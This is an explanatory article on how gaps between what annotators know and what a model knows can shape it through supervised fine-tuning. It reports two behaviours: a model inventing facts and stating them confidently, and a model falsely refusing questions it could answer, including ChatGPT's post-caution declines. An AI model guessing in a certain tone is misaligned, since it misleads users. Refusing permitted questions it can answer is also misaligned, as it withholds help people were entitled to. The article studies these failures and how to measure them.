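# Knowledge gaps between human annotators and the language models they write demonstrations for

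## How demonstrations are written, and what it means for a model to know something

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on example answers that people write. The writer of an answer and the model that learns from it do not know the same things. A writer may include a fact the model never learned, and training on enough such answers may teach the model to state details confidently whether or not it knows them. A writer may also answer "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered, which may teach the model to withhold answers it knows. How often either happens depends on who writes the answers, what they are allowed to look up, and what the model already knows.

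Developers first train a neural network to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a *base model*. The model's *parametric knowledge* is whatever it can state from its own weights, without a search engine or a document to consult. A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. To make it a better assistant, developers train it on *demonstrations*, each of which is a prompt together with an answer for the model to copy. This further training, called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), makes the model more likely to produce those answers. Researchers who think of it as copying an expert call it behavior cloning. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model writes its own answers and training rewards those that score well.

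*Annotators* are the paid or volunteer workers who write or judge training answers. Papers also call them labelers, demonstrators or AI trainers. Demonstrations usually come from human annotators or other language models, according to Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

The two failures at issue are hallucinations and false refusals. A *hallucination* is a false factual claim stated as if it were known, though usage varies. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. A *refusal* here means an answer of "I don't know", not the declining of a dangerous request. A *false refusal* is a refusal of a question the model could have answered correctly.

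An annotator who wanted to fit an answer to the model would need a list of what the model knows, and no such list exists. Sometimes the model does not exist yet either. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model from 2025, on OASST1, a collection of crowd-written conversations from 2023, so the writers could not have consulted the model. Different models would also need different lists. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, put the same trivia questions to several models and found that each knew a different share of them.

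### Asking many times and counting

Researchers can tell what a model knows only somewhat better than annotators can. Kim and colleagues point out that nobody can verify from the outside whether a model has a piece of knowledge. A wrong answer may mean that the model lacks the fact, or that it has the fact but didn't produce it in response to that particular question. Researchers therefore infer knowledge from behavior. They ask the model the same thing several times or in several wordings, count the correct answers, and treat the fact as known if the count is above a set threshold.

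One question is too few because a model's answers vary. Part of the variation is deliberate randomness. Under *greedy decoding* the model always takes the likeliest next word, while under *sampling* it draws among the likely ones, so that two runs can end in two answers. Gekhman and colleagues used both. They put each question to a base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, behind ten different sets of four worked examples, and for each set they took one greedy answer and 16 sampled ones, or 170 answers in all. Then they sorted the questions:

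| Label | Rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all ten greedy answers correct | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some greedy answers correct, but not all | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | no greedy answer correct, at least one sampled answer correct | 17% |
| Unknown | no correct answer at all | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues count everything above the bottom row as known, which gives 64%. For the same model, the figure would be 47% if "known" required at least one correct greedy answer, and 24% if it required all ten to be correct.

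Cheng and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and counted a question as known only if all ten were correct. By that standard, Llama-2-7b-chat, which is an assistant rather than a base model, knew 45% of the test questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and 25% of a set of real Google queries. With a lower threshold, more questions counted as known.

Real demonstrations are longer than trivia answers and mix many facts, so Becker and colleagues tested knowledge of individual *claims*, which are checkable statements taken from a longer answer. They used a second model, gpt-5-mini, to split each OASST1 answer into claims and write five questions about every claim that called for factual knowledge. The base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of the five questions got a confirming answer and at most two got a contradicting one. Requiring confirming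 answers to two different questions guards against a question that gives the answer away, and the rule allows some contradictions because a vague question can have several right answers.

Of 39,853 such claims, 79.4% counted as known to Qwen3-4B-Base. The figure for a different base model, OLMo 3 7B, was 80.7%. These claims come from text that people wrote, whereas most experiments on knowledge gaps use a stand-in for the human annotator. The results suggest that the model did not know about a fifth of the factual content, but that share depends heavily on the rule for counting a claim as known. When Becker and colleagues required three questions with two confirming answers each, the known share fell to 53.6%; when they ignored contradictions, it rose to 84.7%. The unknown share of the same answers therefore ranges from 15% to 46%. Both models are also small, and a larger one would presumably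 know more.

The wording of a question can affect whether a model answers correctly, even without randomness in decoding. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used deterministic decoding and varied only the phrasing, with checks that every paraphrase asked for the same information. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% correctly as originally worded, 49.2% in at least one wording, and 25.0% in every wording. Any of the three is a defensible measure of how much of SimpleQA the model knows.

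The instruction around a question can substantially change how well a model scores on it. Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, tested 18 open-weight models, keeping the facts and answer options fixed and changing only the neutral framing. In the worst case, asking for a concise answer lowered a model's score by 26.5 percentage points. The test was multiple-choice and included "I don't know" as an option, so some of that drop may reflect a change in how readily the model picked that option.

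Other results vary less with the wording of the question. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tests whether models recognize named entities, and its two question templates gave the same verdict on 90–91% of records. The disagreements were close to the threshold, so the wording seems not to change the verdict in clear cases. One way to handle borderline cases is to include a fact only if the model answers both the original question and a paraphrase correctly, as *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) does.

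If one correct answer is enough to count a fact as known, trying more wordings can move a fact from unknown to known but never back. Kim and colleagues conclude that any count of inaccessible facts is an upper bound. In practice, labels based on about ten paraphrases largely agreed with those from a pool of 30, but "unknown" still means only that no wording tried so far has produced the correct answer.

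*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that looking inside the network is an easier way to find out what a model knows. A model may correctly complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", then wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" too. Both completions draw on the same strong association, so the internal states look much alike. On LLaMA-3-8B, detectors scored 0.86 to 0.93 on errors with no such association behind them (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors of the "Chicago" kind. The internal signal mostly shows that the model is recalling something, whether or not it is true.

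### Facts that a model stores but does not recall

Dividing facts into known and unknown also hides the difference between a fact that is missing from a model's weights and one that is there but that the model fails to produce when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this difference. They give the example of Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may name the club when asked about the band, yet fail to name the band when asked about the club.

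The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight answers to each question. A fact counted as *encoded* if the model was right more than half the time on either of two tasks that recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared in training. In one, the model continues the original passage, cut off just before the answer. In the other, it answers a direct question after the same passage. A fact counted as *known* only if the model was right more than half the time on each of four questions asked without the passage, two phrasings in each direction.

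GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% directly, and still failed on 11–12% when allowed to write out intermediate reasoning first ("thinking"). Rarity made recall much harder but barely affected encoding. For Gemini-3-Pro, encoding fell from 99.5% on the most-viewed fifth of pages to 94.5% on the least-viewed fifth, whereas direct recall of the encoded facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed that order. The reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, which suggests that the model had encoded the link but could not recall it without help.

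Phrasing, on the other hand, had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests. This is consistent with the GPT-4.1 figures above. Calderon and colleagues compared overall performance under two phrasings, and GPT-4.1's average across paraphrases hardly changed either, at 37.4% against 38.3%. Individual questions flip in both directions, and the flips roughly cancel in the average, but they still affect anyone sorting demonstrations fact by fact.

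An annotator who writes an encyclopedic fact in a demonstration for a model of this class is very rarely writing something the model has not stored. But the model would not have produced perhaps three in ten of these facts directly. It is unclear whether "beyond the model" should mean facts it has not stored or facts it would not produce directly. Demonstrating a fact that the model has stored but has trouble recalling might train it to guess, or to find the fact, and Calderon and colleagues suggest training after pre-training as a possible remedy for recall failures. Their evidence is limited because GPT-5 and Gemini-3 are finished assistants, not base models, and Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts. Smaller models also store less. In the Gemma3 family, the 1B version failed to encode 85% of the facts and the 27B version 23%, and recall failures made up a larger share of errors as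 the models grew.

### The four cases

Set the measurement trouble aside for a moment and suppose that every fact is simply known or unknown. Annotator and model can then stand in four relations to a question. Take 100 questions, with invented numbers:

| | Model knows | Model does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator knows** | 40 | 25 |
| **Annotator does not know** | 20 | 15 |

An honest annotator without a search engine answers 65 of 100 questions and writes "I don't know" for the other 35. The model can support 40 of the 65 answers from its own knowledge, but not the other 25. Of the 35 questions the annotator didn't answer, the model could have answered 20 and doesn't know the answers to the other 15.

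Now give the annotator a search engine that finds everything. All 100 questions get a correct answer, and the unneeded refusals are gone. So are the 15 refusals that suited the model, and the count of answers it cannot support rises from 25 to 40. Demonstrations matched to the model would look like neither set:

| Demonstrations | Answers the model can support | Answers it cannot support | Refusals that suit it | Refusals it does not need |
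|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator without search | 40 | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Annotator with perfect search | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Matched to the model | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Allowing more searching therefore reduces unneeded refusals but adds unsupported answers. In practice, rules and annotators fall somewhere between no searching and finding everything. If a search turns up a share *s* of what the annotator does not know, the set contains 25 + 15*s* unsupported answers and 20(1 − *s*) unneeded refusals, or 34 and 8 when *s* = 0.6. The formula assumes that searching works equally well whether or not the model knows the answer. It probably does not, since widely documented facts are both easier to find and more likely to be in the model. In that case, a quick search would remove unneeded refusals faster than it adds unsupported answers. No search rule prevents unsupported answers to the 25 questions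 that only the annotator can answer, because avoiding those would require the annotator to know something about the model.

The threshold decides which column a question falls into. Suppose a stricter test moves 10 of the 40 shared questions, and 5 of the 20 that only the model knew, into the "does not know" column. For the annotator without search, unsupported answers rise from 25 to 35 and unneeded refusals fall from 20 to 15, even though the demonstrations are the same. A study with a stricter threshold will therefore tend to find more unsupported answers, which lead to guessing, and fewer unneeded refusals, which lead to false refusals.

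The example also assumes that annotators who do not know an answer say so. They may instead misremember, guess, or trust a bad source, and write a wrong answer. If that happened on all 35 questions the annotator could not answer, the demonstrations would contain 35 errors and no refusals. On 20 of those questions, training would push the model away from a correct answer it already had.

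## The argument that copying a demonstrator miscalibrates the model

The idea that demonstrations can teach guessing and false refusals comes from a general result about imitation. A learner that copies a better-informed expert picks up the expert's actions without the information that made them sensible. Researchers worked this out on small simulated tasks in 2020 and 2021, and others soon applied it to language models. In 2024 Gekhman and colleagues called it a frequent conjecture about why assistants make things up. The conjecture concerns *calibration*, the agreement between how confident a model sounds and how often it is right. A model should sound surer than its accuracy warrants if it copies a better-informed writer, and less sure than warranted if the writer knows less than it does.

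### Imitating an expert who sees more

Engineers who train a robot by imitation often use a program as the expert and give that program information the robot will not have, such as a full map of the building. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) shows how badly this can fail with an example called Poisoned Doors.

Suppose there are four doors. The first has a lock with a long code that never changes, and entering the code earns 1 point. The other three are unlocked. Each round, one of those three, chosen at random, earns 2 points, and the other two lose 2 points each. An expert who knows which door earns 2 points always opens it. A learner without that knowledge sees the expert open each unlocked door a third of the time, so it learns to pick one of the three at random. It averages (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or minus two-thirds of a point per round.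 With *N* doors the average is −2(*N* − 3)/(*N* − 1), which falls toward −2 as *N* grows. A learner that ignored the expert and worked out the code would earn 1 point per round.

Opening the locked door is roughly like saying "I don't know" in a conversation. It is worth less than a right guess and more than a wrong one. The expert doesn't need the locked door and never opens it, so a learner that imitates the expert gets no practice opening it. Weihs and colleagues add that reinforcement learning afterwards may not fix this, because the learner would have to stop guessing and then find the code by chance.

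They call the difference between the teacher's behavior and the student's the *imitation gap*, and they prove what a perfect imitator ends up doing. Write *S* for the full situation, *f*(*S*) for the part of it that the student can see, and π for a policy, meaning the probability of taking each action. Then, for a student that sees *o*:

π_student(*o*) = E[ π_teacher(*S*) | *f*(*S*) = *o* ]

In words, the student takes each action as often as the teacher does, averaged across all the situations that look like *o* to the student. This assumes the student is flexible enough to learn any policy based on what it sees. More demonstrations therefore don't close the gap. It would close only if the student saw more or the teacher saw less.

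A second example of theirs shows that averaging can also keep a student from learning to look for information. A walker starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it. Say the corridor runs ten steps each way and the student sees only one step ahead. A sensible student would walk toward one end until it could see whether the goal was there, and turn around if it wasn't, which takes 19 steps on average. An imitator doesn't learn to do this, because the teacher never needed to search. It has seen the teacher go left half the time and right half the time, for no reason visible to it, so it steps left or right at random until it comes within sight of an end, and needs 91 steps on average.

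In a two-dimensional version of the corridor, Weihs and colleagues found that students did better when their teachers' field of view was closer to their own. The teachers were programs, but the analogous prediction for an assistant is that demonstrations work best when the writer knows roughly what the model knows. In their remedy, the student imitates the teacher only where a helper network, restricted to the student's view, can confidently predict the teacher's action, and it learns from reward elsewhere.

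Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, found a further problem, which begins after the learner has made its guess. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns to predict the expert's choices and their results. Before choosing, the model correctly gives each box a one-half probability of holding the prize. It then picks box 1 at random. In all its training data, the opened box held the prize. If the model treats its own choice like the expert's, it now predicts a prize with certainty, though the true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. In principle, the model can avoid it by treating its own actions as interventions, which carry no evidence about the hidden facts.

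They also simulated a learner choosing among five slot-machine arms, after modeling an expert who picked the best arm 60% of the time. Two of three runs got stuck on a wrong arm when the learner counted its own pulls as evidence, but all three ended mostly on the best arm when it didn't. Three runs are very few, but Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a similar test with 2,000 pulls and 100 trials per setting. A learner that mistook its own past choices for the expert's did well in some settings, but in others it repeated its first random choice forever, so it was right one time in five. A small change in how noisy the feedback was could determine which of these happened. A learner that discounted its own choices matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

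The model's earlier words in a written answer correspond to its earlier pulls. After inventing a detail, a model may continue as though a knowledgeable person had written it. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the visible text reveals most of what the expert knew, and large when the text is ambiguous.

### Learning to guess

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, applied the argument to language models in a December 2021 post. Gao's starting point was a person who knows more than the model about some everyday matter, and who therefore asks few questions before acting. A model trained to copy that person asks equally few questions, but lacks the knowledge that made them unnecessary. It has to fill the hole from its own expectations. In symbols:

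P(*x*) = Σ_*h* P(*x* | *h*) P(*h*)

Here *x* is the text of the answer and *h* is whatever the demonstrator knew and the model doesn't. P(*h*) is the probability the model assigns to each possible value of *h*, and P(*x* | *h*) is the probability that the demonstrator would write *x* after learning that value. Sampling an answer from the left-hand side is equivalent to drawing a value of *h* from P(*h*), then writing what the demonstrator would have written after seeing it. Ortega and colleagues make the same observation about their boxes.

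For example, an annotator gets a prompt asking when a little-known composer was born, looks it up, and writes "She was born on March 14." The model has no information about the birthday, so for the model *h* could be any of 365 dates, each about equally likely. The annotator would have stated any of those dates just as plainly. After training on many examples like this one, the model is asked about another composer whose birthday it has no information about. The formula gives each date a probability of 1/365 and "I don't know" a probability of zero, because no date would have made the annotator write "I don't know". The model therefore states a date in the annotator's certain tone and is right about 0.3% of the time.

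The usual training loss directly produces this miscalibration. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the demonstrated answer, and training minimizes it. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates has a loss of ln 365, or about 5.90, on each unknown birthday. If it reserved half its probability for "I don't know", each date would get half as much and the loss would rise to 6.59. Reserving nine-tenths would raise it to 8.20. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives no probability to "I don't know", even though it ought to give that answer to all these questions.

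Now suppose the annotator's search fails for one birthday in ten, nothing in the question shows which ones, and the annotator writes "I don't know" for those. The model copies that rate too, so on 1,000 birthdays it doesn't know, it refuses about 100 times and gives about 900 dates, of which two or three are right. The refusals don't improve its calibration because they fall at random.

The model's probability of 1/365 for each date is perfectly calibrated as a prediction of the annotator's next words, and someone who sampled many answers would see the dates vary. But a reader sees only one date, stated as fact, so the wording conveys too much confidence. Self-delusion can make this worse. If annotators often mentioned star signs, a model that happened to write "August 2" would probably go on to call the composer a Leo, which would make the answer look better researched.

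People draw on far too much unstated knowledge for a developer to put all of it into the prompt, though in principle doing so would solve the problem. Gao emphasized that the model gives no sign when something is left out. The unstated knowledge *h* can also be a skill. A person who is good at mental arithmetic will skip the calculator, and a model that copies this will skip it too, even if its arithmetic is bad. Gao expected the problem to persist even in models more capable than people, because the copying objective does not reward calibration. Reinforcement learning does reward it, but it may also teach the model to exploit flaws in the reward.

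The argument soon appeared in OpenAI's (2022) announcement of ChatGPT, which listed plausible but wrong answers as a limitation and gave several reasons why they were hard to fix. One was that supervised training misleads the model, because the ideal answer depends on "what the model knows, rather than what the human demonstrator knows". The announcement also says that OpenAI gave its trainers model-written suggestions to help them compose answers. These could narrow the gap by giving trainers some idea of what a model would produce. But a fluent suggestion may be a guess, and if a trainer corrects it by searching for the answer, the demonstration again contains knowledge the model lacks.

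John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought the argument to a wider audience in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he asked listeners to picture the model as containing a *knowledge graph*, a network of facts from pre-training, and fine-tuning as learning a small function that reads answers off the graph. If a demonstration gives the genre of Star Wars as science fiction and the graph already contains that fact, the model learns to output correct answers. If a demonstration names "Solo" as the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph doesn't contain that film, the model learns to answer whether or not the graph contains the answer.

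The Han Solo example is memorable, but a model could work out "Solo" from the question itself, so birthdays are a better example. The argument also assumes that a small function reads from a fixed graph, and the objections discussed below depend partly on this assumption.

In the same talk, Schulman distinguished wrong guesses from what The Decoder calls pattern completion, which includes continuing with a mistake the model made earlier. Wrong guesses correspond fairly well to the imitation gap, and pattern completion to self-delusion. Matching demonstrations to the model's knowledge would directly reduce wrong guesses. It would reduce continued mistakes only indirectly, because the model would make fewer initial mistakes to build on.

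Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, made the argument at greater length that same month and drew the sharper conclusion that supervised fine-tuning alone cannot make a model truthful. He limits the claim to questions where the user wants facts from the model's own memory. If the user supplies a document to summarize, the relevant information is in the prompt, so the annotator has little private knowledge to draw on. If the user asks for a story, they want the model to invent things.

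Goldberg argues that the effect of training on a factual question depends on whether the model already knows the demonstrated answer. If it does, training strengthens the link between question and answer, as intended. If it doesn't, the model may memorize that one answer, which Goldberg considers harmless but useless because fine-tuning is meant to improve answers to other questions. Or the model may generalize and learn to make up answers. Nobody can filter out the examples whose answers the model doesn't know without a list of what it knows.

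Goldberg says this argument "provably holds", which is too strong. The theorem about the imitation gap covers a perfect imitator on the situations it was trained for. It doesn't establish how a real network, after a few thousand demonstrations, will respond to a new question. Whether the network memorizes or generalizes is an empirical question, and the size of the harm depends on the answer.

Recent versions of the argument are more measured. Becker and colleagues write that fine-tuning teaches a model when to answer, how much detail to give and how confidently to state it, and that demonstrations beyond the model's knowledge reward it for giving valid-looking answers when it is uncertain. The point about detail matters for long answers, because an annotator who adds an exact date to every event teaches the model to be that precise. A model that knows only the rough outline must then either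 be less precise or invent the dates.

### Learning to withhold

The same averaging works in the other direction when the annotator lacks information the model has. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (Wee and Baghdadi, 2024) gives the example of an annotator who doesn't know who succeeded Joe Biden and writes "I don't know", while the model has the answer. Here the hidden variable is the annotator's ignorance. A model that copies annotators perfectly refuses a question as often as they refused similar-looking questions.

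How much harm that does depends on which questions the model treats as similar. In the invented example of 100 questions used earlier, the honest annotator without a search engine refused 20 of the 60 questions that the model could answer (33%) and 15 of the 40 that it couldn't (38%). These rates are so close that the model's own uncertainty barely predicts when the annotator refuses. Relying on that uncertainty would reduce the model's loss very little, so training would favor a better predictor.

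If the annotators follow football and know nothing about opera, their refusals cluster on opera, and the model may learn to refuse by topic. It may then refuse opera questions it could answer while still guessing about football. Goldberg makes a similar point about deliberate rules. A developer can train a model to say "I don't know" to every question about people, but this is a very weak substitute for saying it when the model doesn't know the answer.

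Obscurity would be a better cue, since models also have more trouble with rare facts. But a large model still knows many facts that are too obscure for most people to know. Calderon and colleagues report that Gemini-3-Pro can directly recall about 60% of the tested facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages. An annotator working from memory would know hardly any of them. A model that learned to refuse every question at that level of obscurity would refuse wrongly more often than not.

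Ideally, the model would learn to refuse when it is uncertain, and some sets of demonstrations would encourage this. If the annotator still refuses 35 questions, but 30 of them are among the 40 the model can't answer and only 5 are among the 60 it can, the refusal rates are 75% and 8%. The model's uncertainty then predicts refusal well, and a model that learns this pattern may end up refusing roughly the questions it can't answer, even though the annotator was never thinking about the model. So annotators' ignorance isn't necessarily a problem, provided they are ignorant of the same things as the model.

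This also requires a signal of uncertainty inside the model that training can use. The Decoder reports that Schulman thought there was one, at least for simple questions. On that view, demonstrations can show a model how to express doubt, but reinforcement learning has to teach it when to do so. Cheang and colleagues studied errors in which a strong but wrong association resembles knowledge in the model's internal states. These errors suggest that the signal fails in some cases.

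To find out which cue a model has learned, a researcher would need questions on which the cues would lead to different responses, such as an obscure opera fact that the model reliably gets right and a football question that it reliably gets wrong. Counting refusals before and after training can't show which cue the model learned.

Gao thought learned withholding was less dangerous than learned guessing, though still worth avoiding. In Gao's version of withholding, the model gathers information it doesn't need and then discards it, so its decision is no better than the person's. This wastes resources and misleads people about what the model can do. A model that has learned to guess inserts false assumptions with high confidence, and nobody notices. This ranking seems right for an ordinary user, because a refusal at least tells them to look elsewhere. It is less clear for anyone testing a model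 for dangerous knowledge, because they could mistake a learned refusal for a real gap.

Gao also noted that a model can guess in one area and withhold what it knows in another. The balance probably shifts toward withholding as models improve, because annotators will more often have less general knowledge than the model. Recent events and private documents are exceptions, because an annotator can look them up and the model's pre-training won't have covered them.

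Accounts of withholding differ on what the annotator does wrong. The Decoder's summary of Schulman's talk describes training with "incorrect answers", whereas Wee and Baghdadi refer to "I don't know". Wrong answers lead to more false claims, while admissions of ignorance lead to refusals. The Decoder also uses the word "withhold", which fits refusal much better. So does Goldberg's essay, which largely restates the talk and describes a model learning to abstain when it does know the answer. A study that counts only false refusals would therefore miss the damage from wrong answers.

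False refusals can also have causes other than annotators' ignorance. OpenAI's announcement says that training ChatGPT to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly, and that the model might claim not to know an answer but give it correctly when the question was slightly reworded. This shows that ChatGPT withheld things it knew, but not that it learned to do so from people who didn't know them.

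Both failures may occur together when another model takes the annotator's place. In early 2023, many developers were fine-tuning small open models on answers from ChatGPT or related models. Goldberg warned that the small model probably knows a different set of facts, so copying would teach it to make things up where only the larger model knew the answer, and to abstain where only the larger model didn't. Schulman similarly predicted that Alpaca, one of these small models, would learn to follow instructions but also hallucinate more. Wee and Baghdadi later tested the idea by training a LLaMA model on answers from a larger one, which stood in for the human writer. The smaller model gave more wrong answers than when it trained on answers matched to its own knowledge.

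### Objections, and what would settle them

Readers raised several objections in the comments under Goldberg's essay. One argued that Schulman's picture holds only if fine-tuning adjusts the last few layers and leaves the knowledge graph alone. Developers often update all the weights. In that case, the commenter wrote, a demonstration of an unknown fact may simply teach the model that fact, much as pre-training does, and nobody thinks pre-training teaches a model to lie. Another reader agreed, arguing that training on the Han Solo example makes the model more likely to say "Solo" next time, which is the intended result.

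This is partly right, because the formula assumes that *h* stays hidden, and a fact that the model has stored is no longer hidden. But storing one composer's birthday doesn't help the model with the next composer's. The comparison with pre-training is also weaker than it looks, because base models invent facts when a text calls for ones they lack. Gao treated pre-training as the same kind of copying on a larger scale, with the same fault. Fine-tuning is also a poor way to store facts. Becker and colleagues point out that a model needs to see a new fact many times to learn it reliably, and that the fine-tuning stage is comparatively small. Gekhman and colleagues found that their model learned new facts slowly, and that hallucination increased as it learned them.

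An experiment could test the objection more directly by varying whether the model has learned a fact before the demonstration. Researchers would choose two matched sets of facts that a base model can't answer questions about, teach it the first set through further pre-training on many differently worded documents, and confirm that it can now answer questions about that set. They would then fine-tune one copy of the model on questions about the first set and another on questions about the second, updating all the weights and including the same few examples of "I don't know" in both. The answers would be of the same kind and quality, so the copies would differ only in whether they had already learned the facts. If full fine-tuning simply stores whatever is missing, both copies should behave alike on new questions. If the mismatch teaches guessing, the second copy should make up more answers.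 Repeating the comparison with only the last layers trainable would show whether the choice of weights matters as the commenter supposed.

Another commenter asked why a model would learn to lie when every answer it sees is true. The reply is that the problem arises when the model answers the next question. Memorizing could avoid this problem, since a network with billions of weights could learn that a particular composer was born on March 14 and conclude nothing about composers in general. Goldberg allows for such memorization and calls it harmless.

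To tell whether a model is memorizing or generalizing, we need to measure three things during training: its accuracy on the demonstrated questions, how often it invents answers to new questions that the base model couldn't answer, and its error rate on new questions that the base model could answer. If the model only memorizes, the first improves and the other two don't change. If it learns to guess, it invents answers to new questions it can't answer instead of refusing. If it makes more errors on questions it used to get right, the new facts are interfering with old ones. That would be harmful, and many papers would count it as hallucination, but it isn't the failure that Gao and Schulman described.

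Gekhman and colleagues' result is evidence against the idea that the memorizing is harmless, since the damage in their experiments grew with the number of new facts learned. However, their study was about how well a model uses the knowledge it already has, so interference could explain some or all of the damage. Varying how closely the test questions resemble the demonstrations would also help. A model that has learned "always supply a date" should invent more birthdays but not many more capital cities, whereas a model with a general disposition to answer should invent more of both.

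The argument is harder to apply to skills. One reader cited a report that fine-tuning had taught GPT-4 to add numbers it previously got wrong. If the report is right, the model learned to add from demonstrations beyond its ability, instead of learning to give answers it didn't know. This is probably because a method for addition works on new sums, while knowing one person's birthday doesn't help the model predict another's. The argument is therefore stronger for arbitrary facts than for answers that follow from a rule the model can learn.

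The last objection came from a commenter who noted that in OpenAI's own tests of InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, supervised fine-tuning reduced hallucination and reinforcement learning raised it again. This counts against the claim that copying demonstrations causes hallucination and reinforcement learning fixes it. It is weaker evidence against the knowledge-gap argument, which predicts only that, of two models fine-tuned in the same way, the one whose demonstrations go further beyond its knowledge will guess more. Both could still hallucinate less than the base model if fine-tuning also taught them other helpful habits, such as sticking to the question. Testing the argument therefore requires keeping the fine-tuning method the same and varying only how many of the facts in the demonstrations the model already knows.

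## What annotators were told, and what their answers contain

The rules annotators work under give some idea of which failure their demonstrations could cause. An annotator who may search and must always attempt an answer will write different demonstrations from one who works from memory and admits to gaps. Developers publish few of these rules, and they often keep the demonstrations private too, as Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues pointed out in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), the paper that released OASST1.

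Three OpenAI projects also left some record. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web, in *WebGPT*. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how InstructGPT was made, and OpenAI's announcement of the ChatGPT model adds a few details about ChatGPT's trainers.

| Collection | Writers | Looking things up | Not knowing the answer | Model-written text |
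|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 56 contractors, most with a degree | Required, in a browser the model also gets | Could skip nonsensical or controversial questions | No drafts described |
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors | Not covered in the printed instructions | Not covered, but helpfulness came before truthfulness | No drafts described |
| ChatGPT | "AI trainers", number not given | Not stated | Not stated | Suggestions available |
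| OASST1 | Over 13,500 volunteers | Expected, since facts had to be verified | Flag unverified information, don't dodge the question | Unedited pasting banned |

The instructions are only a rough guide to what annotators did. Schulman, who worked on both WebGPT and InstructGPT, said on the podcast Talk RL in 2022 that the manuals for such tasks were becoming unwieldy because staff kept adding rules for more situations. Annotators probably didn't apply every rule every time.

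### Writers and their sources

OpenAI hired InstructGPT's writers through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and chose them mainly for their judgment about sensitive content. Candidates had to agree with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better. They also wrote answers to sensitive prompts and named the topics and groups for which they could recognize sensitive speech. None of this tested how much they knew. Seventeen of the 19 who answered a survey had a university degree and none had a doctorate, so most were probably well-educated generalists.

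A writer's knowledge matters more for some prompts than for others. Ouyang and colleagues classified 12.4% of the prompts they used for ranking model outputs as open questions, which a person answers from memory or by looking something up. Another 15.3% asked for summaries, rewrites, extracts or answers based on a supplied text, so the model had access to most of what the writer saw. The largest group, 45.6%, asked for new text, which may or may not need facts. If the demonstrations had a similar mix, the knowledge gap would have most directly affected about an eighth of them.

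WebGPT comes closest to removing the gap. Its demonstrators had to support their answers with trustworthy references, and Nakano and colleagues gave them and the model essentially the same browser, with the same pages and nearly the same commands. However, when the model writes its final answer, it sees only the question and the passages it has quoted, while a demonstrator also remembers everything else they have just read and whatever they knew beforehand. If a demonstrator's answer included a detail that no quotation supports, it would still teach the model to supply details of its own. The method is also slow, since the 6,209 demonstrations took about 15 minutes each, or roughly 1,550 hours in total.

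OASST1's volunteers also looked things up, but the model gets only their answers. Kilcher and colleagues report that writing a reply often involved outside research, and the project asked in its guidelines for information that credible sources had verified. The likely result is few refusals and many unsupported answers, as with the annotator who had a search engine in the invented example of 100 questions.

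Each detail an annotator adds is another chance to go beyond what the model knows. The project encouraged volunteers to write longer messages by showing a progress bar under the text box on its website. In its guidelines, it invited further details that expand on the request, though it also asked volunteers to be concise. OpenAI mentions a similar bias among ChatGPT's trainers, who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

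OASST1 had one rule about what the assistant could know, which told volunteers not to supply information "inaccessible to the assistant, such as the current weather". Anyone can apply that rule to the weather, but applying it to a composer's birthday requires testing whether the model knows the date.

A few people can also produce much of a dataset. Five contractors produced about half of WebGPT's data, counting both demonstrations and comparisons, and a small number of very active volunteers wrote a significant share of OASST1. Gaps in a few people's knowledge could then become patterns in the data, as in the earlier example of annotators who know nothing about opera.

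Hiring specialists would reduce that risk but would probably widen the gap in the other direction. A cardiologist can answer questions about the heart that a generalist couldn't, and can add details from memory that a generalist would never look for. Better searching has the same effect on the demonstrations. Specialists might still be worth hiring for their accuracy, since Nakano and colleagues note that checking an answer often takes expertise even with a search engine.

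### When the annotator did not know

No published count shows how often annotators wrote "I don't know" because they didn't know. The available rules suggest that it was uncommon.

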